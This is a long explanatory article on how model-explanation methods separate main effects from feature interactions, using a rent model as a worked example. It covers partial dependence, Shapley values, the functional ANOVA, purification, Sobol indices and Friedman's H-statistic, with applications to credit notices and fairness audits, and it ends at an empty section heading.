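# Separating main effects from interactions in model explanations: the measures and how people read them

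## What main effects and interactions are

A predictive model, such as one that estimates a flat's rent or a borrower's risk of default, is a function that takes a list of inputs, called features, and returns a number. Any part of that number that depends on one feature alone is that feature's main effect. Any part that arises only when certain values of several features occur together is an interaction. Statisticians have long studied interactions with factorial experiments, which cover every combination of the factors of interest. *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence through the Lens of Feature Interaction* (Tsang, Enouen and Liu, 2021) traces the practice to nineteenth-century crop research at Rothamsted in England.

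### A model of rents

Take a made-up model of monthly rents with two yes-or-no features. C is 1 if the flat is central and 0 if it is not. B is 1 if the flat has a balcony and 0 if it has none. The model is

rent = 500 + 200C + 50B + 100CB

The last term counts only when C and B are both 1. There are four kinds of flat and so four possible rents:

| | No balcony | Balcony | What the balcony adds |
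|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the centre | 500 | 550 | 50 |
| Central | 700 | 850 | 150 |

A balcony is worth 50 outside the centre and 150 inside it, so what it adds depends on where the flat is. Likewise, a central location adds 200 to a flat without a balcony and 300 to a flat with one. Friedman and Popescu (2008), in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*, define two features as interacting if the change in the output from changing one of them depends on the value of the other.

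Without the last term, the four rents would be 500, 700, 550 and 750, and a balcony would add 50 to the rent of every flat. Such a model is additive, meaning that its output is a sum of functions of one feature each. An additive model can still be nonlinear. Rent could climb steeply with floor area and then level off, and the model would still be additive as long as the curve had the same shape for every flat. The function sin(x₁ + x₂), an example from Tsang and colleagues, is not additive despite its plus sign, because it cannot be written as a function of x₁ plus a function of x₂. Interactions need not be products of numbers. For example, a model that rates film reviews has to treat "not good" as negative, although "good" on its own counts in a film's favour.

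The order of an interaction is the number of features in it, so the term 100CB has order two. If the extra 100 for a central balcony applied only above the third floor, location, balcony and floor would form an interaction of order three. The formal test for three features is similar to the one for two. Three features have no third-order interaction if one can write the function as a sum of three functions, each of which leaves out a different one of the three features.

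### Averaging over the other features

A balcony that adds 50 in one place and 150 in another has no single worth, so its main effect has to be an average. More exactly, a main effect is the part of a model's output that depends on one feature alone, after averaging over the others. A common way to average is partial dependence: the average prediction when the analyst fixes one or more features and the rest take their values from the data. For the balcony it is

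PD(b) = [ f(c₁, b) + f(c₂, b) + … + f(cₙ, b) ] / n

where f is the model, n is the number of flats in the data, and c₁ to cₙ are the locations of those flats. To compute it, the analyst gives every flat in the data a balcony, whatever it has in reality, leaves its location alone, and averages the predictions. Then the analyst takes all the balconies away and averages again. If half the flats are central, the first average is 700 and the second is 600, so a balcony adds 100 on average. In a model with more features, each flat keeps all its other values during this exercise.

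An interaction is the part of the output that remains after subtracting the effects of the individual features and, for interactions among three or more features, the effects of the smaller groups. Suppose the four kinds of flat are equally common, so the average rent is 650. A central location raises the prediction by 125 above that average and a balcony raises it by 50, which gives 825 for a central flat with a balcony. The model predicts 850, and the remaining 25 is the interaction. It is smaller than the 100 in the formula because the averages already include some of the joint effect. How much of a prediction counts as interaction therefore depends partly on convention.

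It also depends on which flats go into the averages. The reference distribution, or background, consists of the values that stand in for features treated as absent. With the same model, the average worth of a balcony would fall from 100 to 60 if only a tenth of the flats were central, and to 50 if the background were a single flat outside the centre without a balcony.

This choice can change the explanation a person receives, even when the person's record and the model stay the same. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, describe a simulated loan applicant who had a recent serious delinquency and was using 53 percent of the available revolving credit. The delinquency accounted for the largest share of the gap in scores when the applicant was compared with a broad sample of applicants who had just passed, but revolving credit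 accounted for the largest share when the comparison was with passing applicants who had more similar delinquency histories.

When features are related, drawing the stand-in values without regard to the features held fixed can produce combinations that hardly exist, such as a basement flat with a balcony. Oh (2026) notes in *How do features act in an individual prediction?* that drawing them from realistic combinations avoids this but changes the question the explanation answers.

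A partial dependence curve is a global explanation, which describes the model across its whole range of inputs. A local explanation accounts for one prediction, such as why the model predicts that a particular flat costs 850. Hiabu, Meyer and Wright (2022), in *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition*, distinguish the two more precisely by what a feature's contribution can depend on. In a global explanation, the balcony's contribution depends only on whether the flat has a balcony, so it is the same for any two flats with balconies. In a local explanation, it can also depend on the flat's other features.

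### Interaction is not correlation

Two features correlate when their values tend to occur together in the data, whereas an interaction concerns how the output responds to the features. The interaction in the rent formula would exist whether many or few central flats had balconies.

*Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution* (König, Günther and von Luxburg, 2024) gives an example of correlation without interaction. Students who do their homework also tend to study for at least ten hours, and the two yes-or-no features agree for 75 percent of students. Doing homework adds 4 points to the exam result and studying for at least ten hours adds 4, each regardless of the other, so the model is additive. Yet each feature on its own accounts for three quarters of the variation in points, because it partly predicts the other. An analyst could easily mistake this overlap for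 an interaction.

Two variables can interact without being correlated. The Analysis Factor's *The Difference Between Interaction and Association* illustrates this with an experiment in which participants take a test, are randomly assigned to training or no training, and then take a second test. Because assignment is random, training is unrelated to the first score. The two can still interact in their effect on the second score, because the first score closely predicts the second without training but matters less with effective training.

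Sudjianto and Burakov give a more extreme example, in which a borrower's risk of default depends only on whether two independent fair coin tosses differ. Knowing the result of only one toss doesn't help predict default, so neither toss has a main effect, and the interaction accounts for all the variation in risk.

### The model and the world

The term 100CB is part of the model and doesn't show whether landlords really charge extra for central balconies. *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (Herbinger, Bischl and Casalicchio, 2023) points out that partial dependence describes the fitted model, not the true relationship. A model fitted to only a handful of central flats with balconies may pick up an interaction by accident, and an additive model cannot contain one even if the market does.

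Friedman and Popescu warn that even a very accurate model can contain substantial interactions that are absent from the true relationship, especially when features correlate strongly. Suppose that rent depends on the square of a flat's floor area, and that a second feature, ceiling area, nearly always equals the floor area. A model that multiplies floor area by ceiling area will predict almost as well as one that squares floor area. Only the first model has an interaction, but the data give little reason to prefer either.

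Explanations in general can also differ between models that are almost equally accurate. In experiments for *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024), a feature ranked first in importance in one such model and eleventh out of twenty in another.

Oh therefore ran each synthetic test twice, first on the true function and then on models fitted to noisy samples from it. On the true functions, the method found no interaction between features that had none. On the fitted models, it reported small false interactions, which could come from the explanation method or from the models themselves. With real data, only the second kind of test is possible, so a claim about the world needs support from outside the explanation.

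### One score per feature

Many widely used explanations give each feature a single number. Suppose a model computes f = x + y + xy, and the reference value for each feature is 0. When x and y are both 1, the output is 3. One unit comes from x, one from y, and the third from their product, which is 0 unless both are present. Which feature gets credit for the third unit depends on the order in which they switch on. If x switches on first, it adds 1 and y then adds 2. In the opposite order, the amounts swap. The Shapley value averages a feature's contribution over all such orders, so each feature gets 1.5.

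That division may be fair, but it loses information. The additive function 1.5x + 1.5y has the same two scores at the same point. Setting y back to 0 lowers the additive function by 1.5 and lowers f by 2, and a reader can't tell from the scores which drop to expect.

In the rent example, the central flat with a balcony costs 350 more than a flat outside the centre without one, and the Shapley value assigns 250 of this to location and 100 to the balcony. According to the model, giving up the balcony would save 150, but a tenant might conclude from the Shapley value that it would save only 100.

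Features can receive the same score even when changing them affects the output differently. *Shapley Sets* (2023) gives the example of the function x₁ + 2x₂x₃, where the features are independent and have mean zero. When all three features equal 1, they receive the same score, although changing x₂ or x₃ alone changes the output twice as much as changing x₁ by the same amount.

A feature's score can be zero even when the feature has both a main effect and an interaction. Hiabu and colleagues work through the example x₁ + x₂ + 2x₁x₂, where the two features are standardised and have a correlation of 0.3. For a person with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −0.7, the first feature has a main effect of 0.4, and its half of the interaction is −0.4. These add up to a score of 0, so a reader would naturally take the feature to be irrelevant.

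*General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) lists this failure to separate main effects from interactions among its pitfalls, and names both Shapley values and LIME, a method that fits a simple linear model around one prediction. The failure seems to occur in models of real data as well as in contrived functions. Oh compared pairs of features with nearly identical scores in models of real data, using labels for how each feature acts, for example on its own or only in combination with others. In between 45 and 57 percent of the pairs, the two features had different labels. The comparison left out features whose label was uncertain or whose effect was negligible.

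### Justifying decisions and auditing models

These distinctions matter when someone has to justify a prediction. In the United States, a creditor who refuses a loan must generally give the applicant the principal reasons, and these must accurately describe the factors the creditor considered. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) examines a procedure that researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed for ranking reasons by a form of Shapley value.

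In their hypothetical case, a short credit history and heavy use of credit raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but only when they occur together. Past delinquency raises it by 3 and recent credit inquiries by 2.5, each independently. The procedure assigns 2 of the 4 points to credit history and 2 to credit use, so a notice with room for two reasons lists delinquency and inquiries. Correcting either omitted factor would have lowered the score by 4, more than correcting either listed one. If the figure for credit use was wrong, nothing in the notice would lead the applicant to check it.

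Ranking factors by what each would change on its own does not always work. Shanklin and colleagues give the example of a penalty that applies if either of two factors is bad. When both are bad, correcting only one leaves the penalty in place, so the ranking would attribute the penalty to neither factor.

In *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on a judgment about a refused phone contract, the Court of Justice of the European Union said it could be appropriate to tell people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. Where features interact, the effect of changing one item of data depends on the values of the others.

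Auditors also run the opposite risk of seeing interactions where there are none. Some auditors of language models look for bias against people who belong to two disadvantaged groups at once, and report an interaction when the combined group fares worse than either group alone. Two independent effects that add up can satisfy this rule. Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues (2026), in *LLM GerryMandering*, tested it on 150 synthetic datasets built to contain no interactions, each with 738 combinations of identities. The rule wrongly flagged an average of 66.1 combinations per dataset. The average fell to 0.09 when they compared each combination with the sum of its separate effects and tested the difference against chance.

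The usual rule also missed real interactions, since two effects that pull in opposite directions can hide them. When Rahul and colleagues planted interactions of known size, the usual rule found 32 percent of them even with an improved statistical test, while the additive comparison found 84 percent. They then audited 13 open language models on fictional Indian personas. With the same statistical treatment, the usual rule flagged 7.1 percent of combinations and the additive comparison flagged 3.0 percent. Gender identity and sexual orientation had the largest interaction in every model.

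## Why the split between main effect and interaction is not unique

The interaction in the rent model was 100 in the formula and 25 after averaging, although the four rents stayed the same. Both figures are correct, because effects can move from one term of a model to another without changing any prediction. To get a single answer, analysts need rules for what belongs in each term. The best-known set of rules is the functional ANOVA (analysis of variance).

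### The functional ANOVA

The functional ANOVA writes a model f with d features as a sum of terms, one for every subset of the features:

f(x) = f₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) + … + f₁₂…d(x)

Here f₀ is a constant, the fᵢ are main effects, the fᵢⱼ are pairwise interactions, and the last term involves all the features at once. *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) traces the decomposition for independent features to work Wassily Hoeffding published in 1948. Ilya Sobol later built on it to measure how sensitive a computer model's output is to each input.

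The equation alone does not determine the terms, since one could put the whole model into the last term and set all the others to zero. The functional ANOVA therefore requires every term except the constant to average to zero over each of its own features, whatever values its other features take. In the rent model, the interaction must average to zero over flats with and without a balcony, both in the centre and outside it. It must also average to zero over the two locations, both for flats with a balcony and for flats without one.

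If the features are independent, only one decomposition meets this constraint. Averaging both sides of the equation over all the features removes every term but f₀, so f₀ must be the mean prediction. Averaging over every feature except xᵢ leaves f₀ + fᵢ, so the main effect fᵢ must be the partial dependence on xᵢ minus the mean. Averaging over all but two features leaves f₀, their two main effects and their interaction. The first three are already known, so subtracting them gives the interaction. Higher-order interactions are determined in the same way.

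Suppose that half the flats are central, half have a balcony, and the two features are independent. The rents then split as follows:

| Flat | Mean | Location | Balcony | Interaction | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the centre, no balcony | 650 | −125 | −50 | +25 | 500 |
| Outside the centre, balcony | 650 | −125 | +50 | −25 | 550 |
| Central, no balcony | 650 | +125 | −50 | −25 | 700 |
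| Central, balcony | 650 | +125 | +50 | +25 | 850 |

### Sobol indices

When the features are independent, the constraint also makes the terms uncorrelated, so their variances add up to the variance of the output. Borgonovo (2021) writes this for two inputs as V = V₁ + V₂ + V₁₂. In the rent model, location contributes 125² = 15,625, the balcony contributes 50² = 2,500, and the interaction contributes 25² = 625. The total is 18,750, the variance of the four rents.

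Sobol indices express a feature's importance as a share of this total. *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs* (Owen and Prieur, 2016) describes two versions. The lower index counts only the variance from the feature's main effect, and the upper index adds the variance from all its interactions. For the balcony, the lower index is 13.3 percent and the upper index is 16.7 percent. A large lower index is evidence that a feature matters, and a small upper index is evidence that it does not. The gap between the two indices is the share of variance from the feature's interactions, here 3.3 percent.

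### Changing the flats in the average

Now suppose that 90 percent of flats are central, with balconies still independent of location. The landlord's formula has not changed, but a balcony now adds 0.9 × 150 + 0.1 × 50 = 140 on average, so its main effect grows from ±50 to ±70. The mean rent rises to 750. Being central adds only 25 to that mean, because most flats are central, while being outside the centre subtracts 225. The interaction shrinks to 5 for central flats and grows to 45 for the others.

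The variance shares change even more. Location's share falls from 83 to 52 percent, and the balcony's rises from 13 to 46 percent. A report that ranked features by Sobol index would show the two as far apart in one city and nearly equal in the other, even though the pricing rule is the same in both.

An analyst can also measure every effect from one reference flat instead of averaging. *Counterfactual explainability and analysis of variance* (2024) calls this the anchored decomposition and notes that it does not need independent features. If the reference is a plain flat outside the centre, the result is the original formula, with its interaction of +100. If the reference is a plain central flat, moving out of the centre subtracts 200 and a balcony adds 150, and a flat outside the centre with a balcony then needs a correction of −100. The same pricing rule therefore looks like a bonus for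 central balconies under the first reference and a penalty for balconies elsewhere under the second.

*On decompositions of multivariate functions* (Kuo, Sloan and colleagues, 2010) places such decompositions in one family. Each one removes a feature from the function by some operation, such as averaging over the feature or fixing it at a reference value, and the choice of operation determines the terms.

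In all these versions, a balcony adds 150 in the centre and 50 outside it, a difference of 100. The averaged versions spread that 100 over the four kinds of flat, as 25 + 25 + 25 + 25 or as 5 + 5 + 45 + 45, and the anchored versions put all of it on one kind. Two analysts who report different interactions for a pair of yes-or-no features can compare this difference to check whether they really disagree.

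With more features or continuous ones, a single number is no longer enough, and the distribution used to compute the averages matters more. *Bayesian Additive Regression Trees for functional ANOVA model* (2025) uses the distribution of the observed data and notes that another choice would give a different decomposition. According to *Functional ANOVA with Multiple Distributions* (2018), analysts in the environmental and climate sciences may be unable to settle on one distribution for a model's inputs.

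### Purification

The problem is most visible in models that consist of separate terms. A GA2M, for example, is a sum of one-feature curves and selected two-feature surfaces, and its appeal is that an analyst can plot each term and read it. But Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, show that such terms can contradict each other across models whose predictions are identical. The rent model can illustrate their point. Each row below gives exactly the same four rents:

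| Constant | Central | Balcony | Joint term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | +200 | +50 | +100 if the flat has both |
| 500 | +300 | +150 | −100 if it has at least one |
| 500 | +250 | +100 | −50 if it has exactly one |
| 650 | ±125 | ±50 | +25 if it has both or neither, −25 if exactly one |

A reader would say from the top row that location and balcony reinforce each other, and from the row below it that the landlord gives a discount on flats with any advantage. The bottom row is the functional ANOVA for independent, evenly split features.

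Continuous features have the same problem. The function x + y + xy appears to have two main effects and an interaction, but it equals (x + 1)(y + 1) − 1, which appears to have only an interaction. Lengerich and colleagues point out that centring each feature at its mean does not fully solve this. When the features are correlated, the product can still be centred in several ways, which imply different strengths for the main effects.

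Their remedy, purification, turns any such model into its functional ANOVA. For each row of an interaction's table, the algorithm computes the weighted mean, subtracts it from the row, and adds it to the main effect of the feature that labels the row. It then does the same with the columns, and repeats both steps until every row and column averages to zero. Finally, it moves the means of the main effects into the constant. The predictions do not change, because every amount subtracted from one term is added to another.

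In the top row of the table above, the joint term is 100 for central flats with balconies and 0 for the rest. With equal weights, the central row has a mean of 50, which moves to the location effect. That leaves −50 and +50 in the central row and zeros in the other. The two columns now have means of −25 and +25, which move to the balcony effect, leaving the same ±25 as before. One pass is enough with equal weights. With unequal weights the algorithm needs more passes, but Lengerich and colleagues found that the first one usually moved nearly all of the mass.

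Purification can overturn what a plot appears to show. Lengerich and colleagues trained boosted trees, a model that adds up many small decision trees, to predict house prices in California, and plotted the interaction between latitude and longitude. Before purification, the most expensive property appeared on the map to be in the Pacific Ocean. Purification removed this pattern, which had arisen because the model had stored part of the influence of the Los Angeles and San Francisco areas in the interaction.

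They also trained models on data about COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. Before purification, many of one boosted-tree model's main effects had the opposite sign from those in other models. Purified main effects agreed much better across models. An auditor who read the unpurified effects could have concluded that a characteristic lowered the risk score when it actually raised the score.

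The training method affects how much purification moves from interactions into main effects. The GA2M algorithm fits main effects before interactions, so purification changed its plots less than those of ordinary boosted trees. Even so, in a GA2M that predicted deaths in intensive care, purification significantly altered the curve for blood urea nitrogen, a laboratory measure that appeared in many interactions.

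The same problem can affect simulated test data. An earlier study simulated pairs of genetic variants to test whether random forests, which average many decision trees, learn interactions, and its results looked discouraging. One simulation had only a product term, and another had the same product term plus two main effects. Lengerich and colleagues purified both and found interactions of equal strength, but main effects of 0.5 in the supposedly interaction-only data and 1.5 in the other. They concluded that random forests are biased toward interactions between features with strong main effects, which is more hopeful than a general failure to learn interactions.

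### Correlated features

When features correlate, the argument that gave a unique split no longer works, and simple averaging can produce interactions that the model does not have. Take an additive version of the rent model, 500 + 200C + 50B. Half the flats are central and half have a balcony, but 80 percent of central flats have one against 20 percent of the others. The mean rent is 625. Central flats rent for 740 on average, partly because most have balconies, and flats with balconies rent for 710, partly because most are central. If the analyst takes each group's difference from the mean as a main effect, the effects are +115 and +85. Adding both to the mean gives 825 for a central flat with a balcony. The model predicts 750, so the analyst finds an interaction of −75 even though the model is additive.

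Owen and Prieur give the general result for a linear function β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ of two standard normal features with correlation ρ. Averages that follow the correlation produce the interaction term −β₂ρx₁ − β₁ρx₂, which grows with the correlation and is zero only when the features are independent.

In 2007 the statistician Giles Hooker, building on work by Charles Stone, proposed a generalised functional ANOVA, partly to stop explanations from relying on regions with hardly any data. It requires hierarchical orthogonality, which means that each term must be uncorrelated with every function of a smaller subset of its own features. For example, the interaction between location and balcony must be uncorrelated with any function of location alone or balcony alone, but the two main effects may still correlate with each other.

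For yes-or-no features, one can work this out by hand. *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula that builds each interaction from terms divided by the frequency of the combination of values. In the additive model above, the interaction is correctly zero. In the original rent model, with the same correlated flats, it is +10 for the two common kinds of flat (40 percent of the data each) and −40 for the two rare kinds (10 percent each). The main effects happen to remain plus or minus 125 and 50.

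*Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models* (2016) explains the problem with requiring main effects to be uncorrelated. If a model's output is just the sum of two correlated features, x₁ and x₂, a decomposition with this requirement cannot return x₁ and x₂ as the main effects, so its plots misstate how the model uses each feature.

Allowing the correlation means that the variances of the terms no longer sum to the total variance. In the correlated rent example, the two main effects and the interaction have variances of 15,625, 2,500 and 400, but the variance of the rents is 26,025. The remaining 7,500 comes from the covariance between the main effects. *Generalized Hoeffding-Sobol Decomposition for Dependent Variables* (2011) extends Sobol indices to this case by adding each term's covariances to its own variance.

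That can make a feature's importance negative. If only 20 percent of central flats had balconies and 80 percent of the others did, the balcony would receive 2,500 − 3,750 = −1,250. Owen and Prieur object that a feature the model ignores would score zero and so rank above the balcony. They prefer to use Shapley values, which cannot be negative, to divide the explained variance among the features. A drawback of their method is that when the model is just x₁, a second feature whose correlation with x₁ is ρ still receives a share of ρ²/2.

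Hooker's split is also unique only if the data contain enough different combinations of feature values. Suppose no flat outside the centre has a balcony. The remaining rents are 500, 700 and 850, and the additive formula 500 + 200C + 150B fits them as well as the original formula with its interaction. Ferrere and colleagues show that, for categorical features, the decomposition is guaranteed to be unique only when every combination of values can occur. Where combinations are missing, they favour the version that puts as much as possible into low-order terms. This choice reflects a preference for simple explanations, which the three rents neither support nor contradict.

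Owen and Prieur note that, for continuous features, early conditions for uniqueness excluded even the ordinary correlated normal distribution. Later work has extended the theory to unbounded features. Even when the split is unique in theory, it can be hard to estimate. *When Are Neural Interaction Discoveries Real?* (2026) warns that higher-order interactions become harder to tell from lower-order structure well before the features are perfectly correlated. If a model must represent an effect at one order, that order may then be arbitrary and change when the model is retrained from another random start. Friedman's H-statistic, which relies on partial dependence, has separate problems with correlated features.

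### The scale of the output

Even with independent features and an agreed set of data, the interaction depends on the units of the output. Many models that predict a probability p add up their terms on the scale of log-odds, which is log(p / (1 − p)). Take a model with two yes-or-no risk factors whose log-odds are −4 + 2A + 2B:

| Risk factors present | Log-odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | −4 | 0.018 |
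| One | −2 | 0.119 |
| Both | 0 | 0.500 |

On the log-odds scale, each factor adds 2 regardless of the other, so there is no interaction. On the probability scale, A adds 0.10 when B is absent and 0.38 when B is present, so the interaction is about 0.28. If the constant were 0 instead of −4, the probabilities with neither, one and both factors present would be 0.500, 0.881 and 0.982, and the interaction would be about −0.28. The two factors would then seem to weaken each other, even though their coefficients were the same.

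For smooth models, *SAILS* (2026) tests for interaction using the mixed second derivative, which measures how the slope for one feature changes as the other feature changes. If the log-odds are additive with slopes β₁ and β₂, the mixed derivative of the probability p is β₁β₂p(1 − p)(1 − 2p). When both slopes are positive, the sign flips because this derivative is positive for p below one half and negative for p above it. Tsang and colleagues credit Ai and Norton with proposing in 2003 that mixed derivatives be used to extract interactions from models of this kind.

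Medical models of survival have a similar problem. The Cox model is a standard tool for predicting the time until an event such as death. In its usual form, it is additive in the logarithm of the hazard, which is the momentary risk of the event. If each of two risk factors doubles a hazard of 1 percent a year, the hazard is 2 percent with either factor and 4 percent with both. The second factor therefore adds 1 percentage point on its own but 2 when the first is present. In *Functional Decomposition and Shapley Interactions for Interpreting Survival Models*, Langbein, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) prove that a Cox model with independent features and no interactions on the log scale has interactions on the scales of hazard and survival probability, which people find easier to interpret.

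A change of scale can also remove an interaction. Lengerich and colleagues discuss the product x₁x₂, a textbook interaction, whose logarithm, log x₁ + log x₂, is additive. Taking logarithms reduces the interaction in the rent model but does not remove it. Any increasing scale that turns rents of 500, 550, 700 and 850 into 0, 1, 3 and 4 does remove it, because on that scale a balcony always adds 1 and a central location always adds 3.

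Some interactions survive every such change. Suppose that central balconies overlook a noisy road, so that a balcony raises the rent from 500 to 550 outside the centre but lowers it from 700 to 650 inside. An increasing scale preserves the order of the rents, so a balcony will still raise the rent outside the centre and lower it inside. Such interactions are called crossovers, because the lines cross when one plots rent against location, with one line for flats with balconies and another for flats without. In 1978, the psychologist Geoffrey Loftus argued that researchers should be wary of interpreting interactions that a change of scale could remove.

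Whether the lines cross can depend on which feature is on the horizontal axis. With the balcony on that axis, the line for central flats stays above the line for the others, although one falls and the other rises. For two yes-or-no features, a safe check is whether either feature's effect changes direction depending on the value of the other. If neither does, some increasing scale removes the interaction.

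An interaction that disappears on another scale may still matter. Loftus was concerned with measures such as memory scores, where equal steps in the score need not mean equal steps in memory. Rent is different because a tenant actually pays the extra 100 for a central balcony. A person weighing a treatment may also care about the change in the probability of survival, even if the model uses a logarithmic scale.

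### True to the model or true to the data

When features correlate, the choice of averages has led to a long dispute about what an explanation should be faithful to. An interventional average lets the absent features vary regardless of the fixed ones, while an observational average uses only values that are realistic given the fixed ones. In the additive rent example with correlated features, observational averages produced the false interaction of −75, which would not appear with interventional averages.

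Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that neither is right in general. They support interventional averages with the example of an applicant who has been refused a bank loan. The applicant wants to know how this model works and what would change its output, so a feature the model never uses should get no credit. To test this, they trained a model of loan defaults on data from the lending site LendingClub and ranked each applicant's features by both kinds of Shapley value. They then set up to ten features to their average values, in order of rank. Following the interventional ranking lowered the predicted risk far more. This is a fair test of fidelity to the model, but it could hardly have favoured the other ranking, because changing an unused feature cannot affect a prediction.

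The objection to interventional averages is that the explanation can depend on the model's behaviour in cases it has learned nothing about, such as the basement flat with a balcony.

The case for observational averages comes from science, where researchers use the model only to learn about the world. Chen and colleagues took real gene activity from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to pick one feature from a correlated group and ignore the rest. Observational Shapley values spread credit across the group and recovered more of the 40 genes than interventional values did. But the researchers got a similar benefit by keeping interventional values and switching to an elastic net, a linear model that spreads weight across correlated features. The elastic net took seconds to fit, while the observational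 calculation took six hours.

Critics object that observational averages assign importance to features the model does not use. In another experiment by Chen and colleagues, a model of mortality had no access to body mass index, but observational values still gave it importance because it correlates with features the model did use. Chen and colleagues suggest that this could help an auditor find a model that relies on stand-ins for a sensitive characteristic, though they add that simpler correlation checks can also do this.

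All the models in these experiments were additive, if we count the models of default and mortality as additive on the log-odds scale, so we can learn little from the results about how the choice affects interactions. Langbein and colleagues come closer to answering that question. They call the interventional decomposition minimal, meaning that it adds no unnecessary terms, and prove that a feature the model doesn't use has no main effect in it. In the observational decomposition, the same feature can appear to have an effect that changes over time. This favours interventional averages for finding out which interactions a model contains, provided that the model behaves sensibly on unusual combinations of feature values.

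*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still calls the choice a source of controversy, and the same choice arises for Shapley interaction values, which need a reference for absent features. Hooker's decomposition is a compromise. It weights combinations of feature values by how often they occur, but when the split is unique, it gives no term to a feature the model doesn't use, because a decomposition without that term already satisfies the constraints.

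Lengerich and colleagues argue for this decomposition over other ways of representing interactions, and they believe the weights should come from the true distribution of the data, which is seldom known. They tried equal weights, the observed frequencies and a mixture of the two, and the choice sometimes changed the purified effects dramatically.

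## Friedman's H-statistic

The functional ANOVA gives an interaction value for every combination of two features' values. A model with 50 features has 1,225 pairs of features, so an analyst deciding which pairs to examine more closely needs a single number for each. Jerome Friedman and Bogdan Popescu introduced such a number, the H-statistic, in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*. Oh notes that it is a global measure.

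Friedman and Popescu's model was a weighted sum of rules. Each rule adds a fixed amount to the prediction for everyone who meets its condition, such as being aged 18 to 33, unmarried and a tenant. A rule that mentions two features doesn't prove that they interact in the model, because other rules can cancel the interaction. Friedman and Popescu therefore measured interactions in the predictions of the whole model. The calculation uses only predictions, so it also works for other kinds of model.

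### The statistic for a pair

The calculation starts with three partial dependence functions, one for each feature and one for the two together. The analyst centres each function by subtracting its mean over the data. If features j and k do not interact, the centred functions satisfy

PDⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ) = PDⱼ(xⱼ) + PDₖ(xₖ)

If they do interact, the two sides differ. The statistic compares the size of that difference with the size of the joint function:

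H²ⱼₖ = Σ [PDⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ) − PDⱼ(xⱼ) − PDₖ(xₖ)]² / Σ PDⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ)²

Both sums run over the rows of the data, using each row's feature values. The result is the fraction of the joint partial dependence's variance that the two single-feature functions do not capture.

In the earlier rent model, half the flats are central, half have a balcony, and the two features are independent. The model has no other features, so the joint partial dependence is the predicted rent, which we centre by subtracting its mean of 650. The centred single-feature functions are ±125 for location and ±50 for the balcony.

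| Flat | Centred rent | Location plus balcony | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the centre, no balcony | −150 | −175 | +25 |
| Outside the centre, balcony | −100 | −75 | −25 |
| Central, no balcony | +50 | +75 | −25 |
| Central, balcony | +200 | +175 | +25 |

The squared differences add up to 2,500 and the squared centred rents add up to 75,000, so H² is 2,500 / 75,000, or about 0.033. This equals the interaction's share of the variance in the Sobol calculation because there are only two features and they are independent.

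H is the square root, about 0.18. Anyone comparing results has to check whether a program or paper reports H or H². The R package *hstats* prints H² by default, while *Supervised Machine Learning Techniques* (2020), an overview for banks, uses H.

### One feature against the rest, and groups of three

Friedman and Popescu also proposed a statistic for whether a feature interacts with anything at all. If it does not, the centred prediction f is the sum of the partial dependence on that feature and the partial dependence on all the others together, written PD₋ⱼ. The statistic is

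H²ⱼ = Σ [f(x) − PDⱼ(xⱼ) − PD₋ⱼ(x₋ⱼ)]² / Σ f(x)²

The denominator is now the variation of the whole model. Suppose rent also depends on floor area, through a separate additive term with a variance of 90,000, and floor area is independent of the other features. The pairwise H² for location and balcony stays at 0.033, because centring removes floor area's contribution from their joint function. The balcony's H² against all other features is 625 / 108,750, or about 0.006.

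Friedman and Popescu suggest using this larger denominator for pairs too if the analyst cares only about interactions that influence the model as a whole. In *Function Trees* (2024), Friedman similarly defines interaction strength as the standard deviation of the pure interaction divided by that of the whole function.

For three features, the statistic removes everything that single features and pairs can account for:

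H²ⱼₖₗ = Σ [PDⱼₖₗ − PDⱼₖ − PDⱼₗ − PDₖₗ + PDⱼ + PDₖ + PDₗ]² / Σ PDⱼₖₗ²

The single-variable functions are added back because each main effect is contained in two of the pairwise functions, so subtracting the pairwise functions removes it twice.

A pairwise score can miss an interaction that depends on a third feature. Suppose a balcony on a central flat adds 100 to the prediction if the street is quiet and subtracts 100 if it is noisy, and half of flats are on noisy streets, regardless of their other features. Averaged over streets, the two effects cancel, so the pairwise H² for location and balcony is 0, even though the H² for balcony against all other features is not.

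Friedman and Popescu tested the sequence on 5,000 artificial rows with 100 features, of which only eight affected the outcome. They had built in one interaction among three features and one between two others. Scoring each feature against the rest identified those five. The pairwise scores then showed that the first feature interacted with the second and third, and the three-way score showed that all three acted jointly. They noted that real data seldom have such sharp distinctions.

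In data on 506 Boston neighbourhoods, Friedman and Popescu found strong evidence that house size interacted with air pollution and with the pupil-teacher ratio in predicting median house value. They found no three-way interactions involving house size.

The *hstats* package adds a figure for the whole model, the share of the variability in predictions that all the main effects together leave unexplained:

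H² = Σ [f(x) − PD₁(x₁) − … − PDₚ(xₚ)]² / Σ f(x)²

Here p is the number of features. In the package's example, a boosted-tree model predicts the logarithm of house prices in Miami from six features. This H² is 0.10, so the main effects account for about 90 percent of the variability on the logarithmic scale. For a linear model without product terms, this H² is 0.

### High scores for negligible effects

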